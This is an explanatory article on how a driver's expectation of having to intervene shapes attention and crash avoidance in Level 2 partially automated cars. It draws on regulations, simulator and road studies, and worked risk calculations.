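# How expected hazard probability shapes attention and crash avoidance in partially automated driving

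## The supervising driver and the chance of having to act

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for long stretches while a human driver watches the road, stays responsible and steps in when needed. The engineering association SAE International classes it as Level 2 in its standard J3016, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Tesla sells it as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Ford and General Motors (GM) have their own versions. The driver's main job is to watch for hazards, which are road events that will lead to a crash unless the car or the driver responds. Because hazards are rare and the car often deals with them, a driver may come to expect never to have to act. Researchers in psychology and traffic safety study how that expectation affects attention and the chance of avoiding a crash when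 the car does not respond.

### What the car does and what the driver must still do

A basic Level 2 system combines two older systems, lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control. In the simulated car used in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), lane-keeping assistance kept the car in its lane, while adaptive cruise control kept it to the speed limit and a set gap behind the vehicle ahead. Commercial systems now do more. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also changes lanes and makes turns, but *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that the driver must still monitor the road.

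The driver's duty stays the same however much a partially automated car can do. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people in the driver's seat are driving whenever driver support features are on, even with their feet off the pedals, and must "steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". Engineers call the driver's remaining work "object and event detection and response", which means noticing what is on the road and acting on it when needed.

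Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, describe this as a change of role from driving to monitoring. They worry that drivers will slip further, into not driving at all, which a Level 2 car cannot safely support. They filmed 12 people driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot version 7 for about 40 minutes each on English public roads. Eleven of the 12 kept their hands off the wheel for more than a minute at least once, and four were wrong at some point about whether the automation was on. Drivers can still watch the road with their hands off the wheel, and one who went 77 seconds without touching it seemed to be watching the traffic but missed the visual warning on the instrument display.

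At Level 3, the active system must perform the driving task instead of the driver and manage all situations, including failures, under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules for automated lane keeping. The driver may look away until the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and can bring itself to a stop.

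Liability follows responsibility for the driving task, so the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and the driver at Level 2. S&P Global (2026) lists manufacturer liability, high cost and weak demand among the reasons carmakers are retreating from Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Walford (2026), however, reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that GM plans to offer an eyes-off system in that car. Even so, most people who use driving automation in their own cars will be supervising it for the next few years.

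Level 2 cars also give warnings, so a driver may get one before a hazard but cannot count on it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2, requires the car to ask the driver to look at the road after at most five seconds of looking away, and to give a stronger warning within three more seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a stop no later than 18 seconds after the driver looked away. These warnings depend on the driver's gaze, regardless of what is happening ahead. The regulation also requires a warning when the system detects that it has reached the limit of what it can handle, but it allows for limits that the system cannot detect, provided that the manufacturer documents them and justifies their safety.

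The 2024 UNECE regulation still required hands on the wheel. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed hands-off driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the car starts without the driver's confirmation. The driver remains fully responsible, and the car checks that the driver is looking ahead. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. UNECE had already acknowledged in the 2024 regulation that driver monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

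### Silent failures and system limitations

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a Level 2 car can give no warning of a hazard. The first is a system limitation, a situation that the automation was not built to handle and that the manufacturer usually declares in the manual. A common example is a stationary object in the lane, which the sensors may not detect. The second is a silent failure, a malfunction that occurs without a warning. For instance, the automation might lose track of a lane boundary and start following another marking on the road.

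Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use the second term more broadly, calling any failure without an alert silent, even when the car has reached a limit it cannot detect. The broader usage makes sense from the driver's seat, because the car carries on whether it has malfunctioned or reached such a limit. The narrower usage is more useful for studying expectation, because drivers could in principle learn a declared limitation in advance and watch for it, but they could not look up a malfunction. The advantage may be small in practice, since UNECE acknowledges that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material.

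In either case, the danger is greatest when there is an expectation mismatch, meaning the driver expects the car to handle a situation that it will not handle. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, think that hazards without a takeover request are probably more common at Level 2 than hazards with one, though this is a judgement rather than a count. Most research has studied hazards with a takeover request. Its findings carry over poorly to hazards without one, because the request tells the driver that it is time to act, and a supervising driver has to work that out alone.

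### Two estimates behind one expectation

"Expecting a hazard" runs together two different estimates. One is how often hazards will arise, written *h* and counted per hour. The other is the share of those hazards that the car will handle, written *r*. The expected need to act is the rate of hazards that the car leaves to the driver:

expected need to act = *h* × (1 − *r*)

In an invented example, a driver expects one hazard per 100 hours and believes that the car handles 99% of them. The driver therefore expects to intervene 1/100 × 1/100 times per hour, or once per 10,000 hours. For someone who drives an hour a day, that means a hazard about every three months but an intervention only about every 27 years, so the driver can expect hazards and still reasonably not expect to have to act on them.

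The figures below, all invented, show how the two estimates trade off.

| Driver | Hazards expected (*h*) | Share the car handles (*r*) | Expected need to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually | 1 per 100 hours | 0% | 1 per 100 hours |
| Level 2, same road | 1 per 100 hours | 99% | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Level 2, same road, less confident | 1 per 100 hours | 90% | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Level 2, busier road, more confident | 1 per 10 hours | 99.9% | 1 per 10,000 hours |

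The driver on the busier road expects ten times as many hazards as the driver in the second row, but no more interventions. Telling such a driver that the road is dangerous may change *h* but leave the expected need to act close to zero. Small changes in *r* matter much more. Raising *r* from 99% to 99.9% cuts the expected need to act tenfold, though a driver would need many years of ordinary use to tell the two apart by experience.

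*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as an example of a rate that developers might accept at Level 2, because the driver will most likely handle the drift. At that rate, someone who drives with the system for an hour a day would experience one failure in just under three years.

The formula is only a way to keep track of the quantities involved, and few drivers can have such numbers in their heads. It also doesn't show that *r* varies from one kind of hazard to another. Suppose that 99 hazards in 100 are vehicles braking ahead, which the car always handles, and the last is a stationary object, which it never handles. A driver who puts *r* at 99% is right on average, but when the stationary object appears, the true value is zero. By then *h* no longer matters, since the hazard has arrived, and only the driver's belief about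 whether the car will handle this hazard counts. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute a set of test-track crashes, which involved 28% of the drivers, to this kind of mistake.

### Trust and perceived risk

Trust is the driver's reported confidence that the automation will cope, so it relates to *r* but not to *h*. A driver with modest trust may still expect almost no interventions on an empty road, and one with high trust may expect several on a chaotic road. After the car had reached a particular obstacle, Pipkorn and colleagues asked drivers to rate their trust that the automation would handle it, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). This rating concerns a single event, and its outcome may have influenced the driver's answer.

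Perceived risk combines how likely a bad event seems with how bad it would be. A driver at 130 km/h can feel in danger because any crash would be severe, yet think it very unlikely that they will have to intervene. In a car park, the same driver may expect to correct the car every few minutes but feel no danger.

These judgements can also respond to different things. Wang and colleagues exposed 48 drivers to silent failures in a simulator and measured trust, perceived safety and situation awareness (the driver's grasp of what is around the car and what will happen next) separately. Marking what the car had detected on the windscreen improved situation awareness most, while showing the car's planned path raised trust most. A change in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that drivers have revised their estimate of how likely they are to have to act, so studies should ask about that estimate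 separately.

### From estimate to outcome

A driver's estimate of how likely they are to have to act could influence a crash in four steps. The estimate may affect attention, meaning where the driver looks and for how long. Attention affects whether the driver detects the hazard. A driver who detects it then decides whether to act or leave it to the car, and the timing and quality of any action determine the outcome.

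A supervising driver can fail at any step between looking at the road and acting. One driver is reading a message when the hazard appears. Another is facing the road but does not register the hazard, an error that Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) discuss as "looked but failed to see" in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*. A third sees the hazard but waits for the car to brake. An alarm that responds to averted eyes helps only the first driver.

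Drivers who think they are unlikely to have to act can still pay close attention. In the interviews behind *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a participant with experience of monitoring aircraft systems described "always looking for it to make a mistake", even when the car performed well. Habit and training can keep people watching for events they rarely encounter.

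Researchers usually measure attention as eyes-off-road time, the share of time the driver is not looking at the road ahead. This measure is coarse because thirty two-second glances away from the road count the same as a single one-minute glance, even though the long glance is much more likely to span an entire hazard.

The usual measure for crash avoidance is time to collision, the seconds left before impact if speed and course do not change. For a stationary obstacle, it is distance divided by the car's speed, so a car doing 70 km/h (about 19 metres per second) is roughly three seconds from an object 60 metres ahead. For a moving vehicle, it is distance divided by the closing speed. Drivers may judge time to collision partly from looming, the growth of the object's image on the retina.

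Time to collision is often more informative than reaction time. A two-second reaction leaves plenty of time to avoid a collision ten seconds away, but almost none to avoid one 2.5 seconds away. Mole and colleagues add that people respond more slowly when a situation is less urgent, so a slow reaction may be sensible. They studied steering failures and used the equivalent measure, which is the time left before the car would cross the edge of the lane.

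### What each kind of evidence can measure

Driving simulators let researchers stage dangerous events safely and repeat them exactly, while recording gaze, steering and brain activity. Their weakness for this subject is that failures happen too often. Mole and colleagues introduced a steering error, often a mild one, into every 15-second trial, or 240 an hour. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated drive contained a silent failure that led towards a motorcycle, and the experimenters had told participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions. Such designs are good for measuring how people respond once something goes wrong, but they provide little evidence about a driver who expects to intervene once in 10,000 hours. They probably make supervising drivers look more alert than they are on the road.

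On a test track, drivers can encounter a harmless obstacle in a real, moving car. Pipkorn and colleagues had 76 people supervise a Volvo for 30 minutes behind a lead vehicle, which then swerved to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The team used video and vehicle signals to time when each driver showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. Each driver encountered the obstacle only once, which kept their surprise close to genuine but limited the study to one observation per driver. Half an hour on a closed track also cannot reproduce the habits of a driver who has used the system for years.

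Naturalistic recordings, from cameras and data loggers in cars that people use every day, can capture those habits, such as how often drivers switch the automation on, where they look and what else they do, but they rarely capture a hazard. At the hypothetical rate of one needed intervention per 10,000 hours, a hundred cars that each log an hour of automated driving a day would record three or four in a year. The recordings of Banks and colleagues fall between naturalistic recording and an experiment, because their drivers used public roads but had a safety driver alongside and followed prompts to hand over and resume control.

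Crash files cover the most serious outcomes, including deaths, but they leave out hazards that drivers dealt with in time, so they cannot by themselves give a rate of failure. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in the US federal records limit what the public can learn. Europe has no central agency to monitor such crashes, according to ETSC. Even a complete file, with second-by-second data on speed, braking and the state of the automation, would show that a driver did not brake, but investigators would still have to infer what the driver had expected the car to do.

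## How drivers come to expect few hazards

Drivers estimate how often they will have to act partly from what others tell them about the car and partly from using it. When the car is reliable, nearly every hour of use gives them another reason to think it can drive without them.

### The irony of automation

This problem is older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it in process plants and on flight decks, where engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. A more reliable system gives the operator less practice and less reason to watch. Takeovers also tend to come when something has gone wrong and the process is harder to control than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

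Bainbridge gave two reasons why operators monitor automated systems badly. First, vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Second, operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A break may relieve fatigue, but the operator may still expect nothing to go wrong.

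The obvious remedies have problems. Operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and they will not watch a screen of target values if they think the computer is very unlikely to fail. Staging extra failures would give them something to find, but Bainbridge thought it would also destroy their trust in the system.

*Ironies of Automation* draws on industrial experience, and some of its arguments apply to driving better than others. Most owners of Level 2 cars still do some driving by hand, so their skills probably fade less than those of a plant operator who only monitors. But a driver may have three seconds to understand a situation, whereas Bainbridge described operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. The point about expectation applies most directly, since it requires only a system that has worked for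 a long time.

### What quiet hours can show

How much should a driver conclude from a long run without trouble? Suppose that failures needing the driver's help occur independently, at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

P(no failure in *n* hours) = e^(−*λn*)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *λ* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* quiet hours, which is ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. For 300 quiet hours, about ten months at an hour a day, the bound is 3/300, or one failure per 100 hours. The driver can be fairly confident that the car does not fail more often than that, but cannot rule out any lower rate.

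| True rate of failures | Drivers who see none in 300 hours | Time until half of drivers have seen one, at an hour a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 5% | About 10 weeks |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 74% | About 2 years |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 97% | About 19 years |

A driver might start out thinking that a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours is as likely as one per 10,000. After 300 hours without a failure, that driver should put the probability of the lower rate at only 57%. Ruling out rates above one per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence would take 30,000 hours without a failure, or 82 years of driving an hour a day.

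The calculations also assume that the car stays the same, but a software update can change it. Some users seem to allow for this. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, some of whom switched the automation off because of new software releases. After an update, some used it only briefly to test its limits, and others stopped using it for a while.

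A quiet record is also evidence only about the hazards it contains. If the car has braked correctly for 300 slowing vehicles, the same calculation puts its failure rate for slowing vehicles below about 1%. That record provides almost no information about how the car would handle a stationary object in the lane, which it may never have encountered. Drivers can make the record even less informative by intervening early. Nordhoff's interviewees often switched the automation off because they expected it to fail, which is sensible, but they never found out whether it would have coped. A driver who always takes over at roadworks, for example, builds a quiet record only on easier roads.

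It can still be reasonable to expect few interventions. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, illustrate the effect of long safe experience with Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, the chance that the next period will be quiet after *n* quiet periods is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). People who have lived near Vesuvius for 20 years can therefore be about 99.9% sure that it will not erupt tomorrow.

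After 300 hours without a failure, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 302 chance of one in the next hour. If the true rate is one per 10,000 hours, that estimate is about 33 times too high. The rule is crude because it initially treats every failure probability as equally likely, but it shows that lack of evidence alone need not make a driver complacent. A cautious driver with the same record would still expect a failure within the year. Drivers who expect none are either relying on something else, such as the car's reputation, or underweighting rare events.

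### Rare events learned from experience

Psychologists have studied that kind of neglect mainly with gambles. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between pairs of options. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample the outcomes of each by pressing it as often as they liked before choosing one for real money.

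One pair of options was a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, with the gamble slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. Each figure comes from only 25 students, but across the six pairs the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare events.

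Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the others.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people simply see too few of these events. Barron and Ursino argue that the underweighting goes beyond this sampling error. The dispute makes little difference for drivers with 300 quiet hours, because nearly all such drivers have seen no failures, but it matters more for training. If sampling error is the whole problem,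 showing drivers a representative set of failures should correct their expectations, but if people also discount the rare events they have seen, drivers may need more than that.

The 2004 result was larger than usual. Hertwig and Wulff report a meta-analysis in which the average gap between described and experienced choices was 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe, and 7 points when both were risky. The gambles also differ greatly from driving. The rarest outcome in the 2004 experiment had a 2.5% chance and the worst one cost 64 cents, whereas a crash is much rarer and much worse. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* points out that researchers have generally studied rarity and severity separately.

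A single severe event can make people expect more hazards. In a study that Hertwig and Wulff describe, young drivers made far fewer hard stops, rapid starts and sharp turns after a serious collision. The effect lasted at least two months and then partly wore off, perhaps because the drivers had begun to accumulate safe trips again. Such events are too rare to keep most drivers alert.

### Trust settles early and limitations fade

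Manuals and warnings could in principle inform drivers about hazards they have not experienced. But according to Hertwig and Wulff, a warning has more influence when it comes before a run of safe experiences than after one, and when warnings and experience conflict, people often rely on their experience.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) followed this process on the road in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours. Limitations they had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

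Even if all 3.5 hours passed without a failure, the 3/*n* bound would rule out only rates above about one failure every 70 minutes. The drivers' trust therefore settled long before their experience could have justified it, although they could also rely on the manual and their general faith in carmakers. Adaptive cruise control handles only speed and distance, so drivers might take longer to learn a Level 2 system. The sample was small, and everyone drove a single route.

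Encountering a system's limitations seems to help drivers understand it. AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023) describes a simulator experiment in which 16 new users of adaptive cruise control drove four sessions about a week apart. One group met only routine difficulties, such as slow vehicles ahead. The other also met rare ones, such as a lead vehicle straddling two lanes. Both groups' understanding improved, but the routine group needed all four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one. The experiment measured knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the better-informed drivers would have watched the road more closely.

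Experience can also correct expectations that began too high. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, measured people's trust before they drove two types of Level 2 car, immediately afterwards, and two weeks later. The participants had overestimated what the cars could do, and driving them brought their trust closer to the cars' real abilities. This is compatible with the findings of Beggiato and colleagues. A first drive can expose common limitations within minutes, but rare ones may not appear until years later, after trust has settled. Better systems will probably make this problem worse by removing the common failures that now remind drivers of their role.

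### Likelihood, severity and the driver who is not in control

A driver who expects few failures might still stay alert because a crash would be so bad, depending on how people weigh the severity of a crash against its likelihood. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* (Perello-March, Burns and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 video experiment by Borowsky and Oron-Gilad. Drivers gave more weight to the likelihood of a crash when they judged hazards in real time, and more to its severity when they judged them afterwards. Under time pressure, people seem to concentrate on whether a crash is about to happen. If the same holds for drivers supervising automation, knowing that a crash would be severe may do little to keep them watching when they think one is very unlikely.

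Perello-March and colleagues tested whether this changes when the car is in control. They used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which rises with activity there, and analysed data from 18 people in a simulator. The car drove itself for about five minutes through suburbs and a busy city centre. A truck then came at it sideways at 60 mph, and the car swerved into a garden fence. Oxygen levels rose above the resting baseline in some regions when the car entered the city, and in more regions during the truck event. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median risk rating was 3 for ordinary driving and 5.5 for the truck event.

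The measurements support the conclusion that people reacted to busy traffic and to a near miss, but not the researchers' stronger conclusion that people who are free of the driving task consider both the likelihood and the severity of a risk. The brain regions involved also respond to visual search, distrust and strong emotion, so activity in them does not show whether someone was thinking about likelihood or severity. The two risk questions used the phrase "sensation of risk or threat", which does not separate the two either. For the baseline, participants sat in a dark, silent simulator, and the city always came after the suburbs.

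The participants were also closer to passengers than to Level 2 drivers, because the experimenters had told them that they would not need to drive or take over. A supervising driver has to estimate the chance of needing to act as well as the chance of a crash. No experiment described here has separated likelihood from severity for supervising drivers.

### What owners report about safety and monitoring

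Most owners of Level 2 cars say they feel safe and still monitor the car. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of drivers conducted between November 2020 and January 2021. The survey kept 1,137 responses, but only about 600 to 650 people answered most of the questions on attitudes. Of those who answered, 89% trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, 87% felt safe most of the time and 88% said they monitored the car's performance most of the time. However, only 62% said they always monitored the road during partially automated driving, compared with 79% during manual driving.

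The respondents were probably more enthusiastic and better informed than the average owner, because the researchers recruited partly through Tesla clubs and among Toyota employees. Eighty percent of them were men. Drivers who know they are supposed to watch the road may also be reluctant to admit that they don't.

An American survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), had less reassuring results. It covered about 200 regular users of each of three systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Names that suggest autonomy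 may contribute, but they cannot fully explain these results, since the figure was higher for Super Cruise than for Autopilot.

The two surveys may be consistent, because a driver can feel comfortable treating the car as self-driving and still watch the road most of the time. Both asked about general attitudes and habits, not how many failures drivers expected. Using a Level 2 car also does not always make people careless. *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), a study in which 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla on the road, reports that driving support encouraged a positive attitude to safety.

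### Models of perceived risk

Some researchers try to predict perceived risk from what is happening around the car. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, 25 people monitored a simulated Level 2 car on a motorway while other vehicles merged in front of it or braked hard. After each event, they rated their perceived risk and trust aloud. In regression models, the relative motion of neighbouring vehicles accounted for most of the variation in both ratings. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) has the wider aim of predicting both what drivers think and how much they rely on the automation.

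Models based on relative motion could help a car brake or merge in ways that feel safe. They are less useful for predicting who will be ready for a rare failure, because they describe a reaction to danger the driver can already see. Before a lead vehicle swerves to reveal a stationary object, such a model would predict low perceived risk because nothing is moving in a threatening way. The driver's readiness at that moment depends on an expectation formed earlier, and no one in the 25-person experiment had to rely on an expectation formed over months of uneventful driving.

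### How well ratings predict behaviour

The usual view is that drivers who trust the automation more watch the road less. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites supporting research going back to 2004, but adds that the relationship between trust and visual attention needs further study.

In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, drivers' trust in their cars only weakly predicted whether they said they supervised them. Trust correlated at only 0.21 with doing other activities at the wheel, and perceived safety at 0.10. Squaring these correlations, trust accounted for about 4% of the differences between drivers and perceived safety for about 1%. The researchers also dropped the question about monitoring the car's performance from their trust scale because it was too weakly related to the other trust questions.

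These correlations could be too low or too high. Most respondents reported high trust, and a narrow range of answers tends to weaken correlations. But they also reported both their attitudes and their behaviour in one sitting, which can produce a correlation where no relationship exists. Gaze recordings would resolve more of this uncertainty than another questionnaire.

Ratings of a specific drive may track behaviour more closely. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 drivers answered questions after every simulated trial. The less they felt that the car had understood their intentions, the more they had steered against the automation. But they were probably describing the steering conflict they had just experienced, and such ratings can match behaviour well without being able to predict it.

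Perello-March and colleagues acknowledge that asking drivers about risk after a drive may mostly measure severity, because people think more about consequences in hindsight. They wrote their own two questions because they knew of no validated questionnaire for perceived risk in driving. On their trust scale, the average rose slightly after the truck event, from 4.3 to 4.7. They attribute this partly to the scale measuring a general inclination to trust automation.

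## Expected hazards and attention to secondary tasks

Secondary tasks are things a driver does that are not part of driving, such as texting or watching a video. A driver who expects almost never to have to act gains little by watching the road, while a phone may show something new every few seconds. How much attention drivers give secondary tasks should therefore depend partly on what they expect to miss on the road, and psychologists have a model of this trade-off.

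### The SEEV model of attention

Christopher Wickens and colleagues began developing the model in 2001 to predict where pilots look. SEEV stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the probability of looking at an area as a weighted sum:

P(area) = *s* × *S* − *ef* × *EF* + *ex* × *EX* + *v* × *V*

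The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how much each property influences the person's gaze. For a driver with a phone, the terms work as follows.

- Salience (*S*) is how strongly an event catches the eye. A phone lights up when a message arrives, while an obstacle far down the road is small and still.
- Effort (*EF*) is the work of moving the eyes and head, and it counts against looking. Gore and colleagues divide the angle to the new area by 90 degrees. A phone in the driver's lap, 60 degrees from the line of sight to the road, would cost 0.67, and one in a mount 18 degrees away would cost 0.2. Looking back up costs the same.
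- Expectancy (*EX*) is how likely the person thinks it is that something new will appear. Modellers use the rate of events as a stand-in, so a busy group chat scores high.
- Value (*V*) is the importance of seeing what is there, or the cost of missing it. Gore and colleagues multiply the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it and add up the results. A phone has no relevance to avoiding a crash, so all its value comes from the conversation.

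Partial automation lowers the road's expectancy, because a driver who no longer steers does not need to keep checking the car's position in the lane. Confidence in the car may also lower the road's value, since seeing a hazard early matters less if the car will brake anyway. Of the two estimates behind the expected need to act, the rate of hazards (*h*) affects expectancy, and the share the car handles (*r*) affects value.

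The invented scores below use Gore and colleagues' scale, on which low is 1/3, moderate is 2/3 and high is 1. The calculation leaves out salience and effort, weights the other two terms equally and converts the totals into shares.

| Driver | Road (expectancy + value) | Phone (expectancy + value) | Share of looking that goes to the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 67% |
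| Level 2, expects to deal with hazards | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 57% |
| Level 2, leaves hazards to the car | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 40% |

Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, instead multiply salience, expectancy and value, then subtract effort. The choice between adding and multiplying greatly affects the predictions for rare hazards. If the terms are added, the severity of a crash still draws some attention to the road when expectancy is zero. If they are multiplied, zero expectancy cancels the value, so a driver who thinks a hazard is impossible has no reason to look for one, however bad the crash would be.

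Tests of the model provide little evidence about which version is right for such drivers, because modellers usually enter ranks rather than probabilities. The lowest expectancy rank could stand for an event that happens every minute or one that happens every 10,000 hours. Cassavaugh and colleagues, for example, gave the road ahead the top rank of 3 on relevance, priority and expectancy, which multiply to 27. The dashboard scored 2 and everything else 4, so the model predicted that drivers would spend 27/33, or 82%, of their time looking ahead.

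With those three broad areas, the model accounted for 75% of the variance in where eight experienced drivers looked in a simulator, but any model that has drivers looking mostly ahead would do fairly well. When Cassavaugh and colleagues tried to predict which vehicles, signs and traffic lights the drivers would look at near intersections, the model accounted for only 3% of the variance, less than the 6% for a model with random scores. SEEV therefore describes reasonably well how drivers divide their attention between road and phone, but it predicts poorly whether they will look at a particular hazard.

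### What a five-second glance costs

Suppose a Level 2 car needs its driver's help once per 10,000 hours and the driver looks at a phone for five seconds. Ten thousand hours is 36 million seconds, so the chance that the car needs help during those five seconds is 5/36,000,000, or about 1.4 in 10 million.

If the driver takes such a glance 30,000 times a year, or about 82 times a day, the glances take up 11% of the driving time for someone who drives an hour a day. The chance that at least one of them coincides with a needed intervention is about 0.4% a year, or some 4,200 cases a year among a million such drivers.

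| How often the car needs help | Chance per five-second glance | Chance per driver per year | Cases a year among a million drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 hours | 1.4 in 1 million | 4% | 42,000 |
| Once per 10,000 hours | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.4% | 4,200 |
| Once per 100,000 hours | 1.4 in 100 million | 0.04% | 420 |

Each glance seems safe because, on its own, it very nearly is. At a rate of once per 10,000 hours, a driver with this habit would go an average of 240 years between cases, and 96% of such drivers would have none in their first ten years, so drivers will rarely learn from experience to change the habit.

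A single glance may be worth the risk to the driver. Someone who would pay $1 million to avoid such a case should pay about 14 cents to avoid one glance, and reading a message may well be worth more than that. At 82 glances a day, the total comes to about $4,200 a year, but the driver decides on each glance separately. Other road users also bear part of the risk and get no benefit from the message.

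Better automation helps less than the table suggests if drivers respond by watching the road less. With a car that needs help once per 100,000 hours, cases fall from 4,200 to 420 a year if drivers' habits stay the same. If the same million drivers stopped looking at the road altogether, there would be 3,650 cases a year, and most of the reduction would be lost.

Many hazards that appear while a driver is looking away would not cause a crash, because the driver may look up in time. Suppose a hazard appears *T* seconds before impact and the driver needs *R* seconds to respond after looking up. The driver can avoid the crash by looking up within *T* − *R* seconds of the hazard appearing, so a glance away from the road lasting *L* seconds leaves them exposed for only *L* − (*T* − *R*) seconds. With three seconds to impact and two needed to respond, a five-second glance leaves the driver exposed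 for four seconds. Five one-second glances leave no exposure, provided the driver takes in enough of the road between them.

For this reason, researchers often count long glances separately, usually those over two seconds. The UNECE rules for Level 2 are more lenient, and a driver could repeatedly look away from the road for almost five seconds without ever getting a warning.

### How glances adapt to traffic and light

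The estimate of 4,200 cases also assumes that drivers look away at random moments. If they looked away only when the car was ten times less likely than average to need help, there would be 420 cases. The number of cases therefore depends heavily on how well drivers can tell when a hazard is likely.

In manual driving, drivers can to some extent adjust how often they look away to suit the traffic situation. Liu, Yuan and Ma (2021), in *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios*, gave simulator drivers goggles that blocked their view for one or two seconds at the press of a button, and asked them to press it as often as possible while they had a good grasp of the situation. The 23 drivers with usable eye recordings blocked their view less often on urban roads than on the motorway. Before a two-second blackout, their gaze shifted from the road ahead towards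 other road users and the speedometer, as if to gather the information they would need.

The drivers also slowed down when the blackouts lasted two seconds. A driver supervising a Level 2 car is less likely to slow down, because the car holds its set speed unless the driver changes it.

Recordings of everyday driving suggest that drivers keep some of this ability when using automation. Morando (2019), in *Drivers’ response to attentional demand in automated driving*, analysed data from two naturalistic studies of cars with assistance systems, including adaptive cruise control and steering assistance. Drivers looked at the road ahead less when the assistance was on, but with or without it, they adapted their glances to the presence of other vehicles and changes in light. Morando concludes that such systems may not reduce drivers' ability to react to hazards.

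That conclusion is too reassuring for silent failures, because a driver can look up more in traffic than on an empty road and still look up less than in manual driving. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites a 2021 study of Tesla Autopilot in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in manual driving and 64% with the automation on. The time they spent looking away from the road rose by half, from 24% to 36%.

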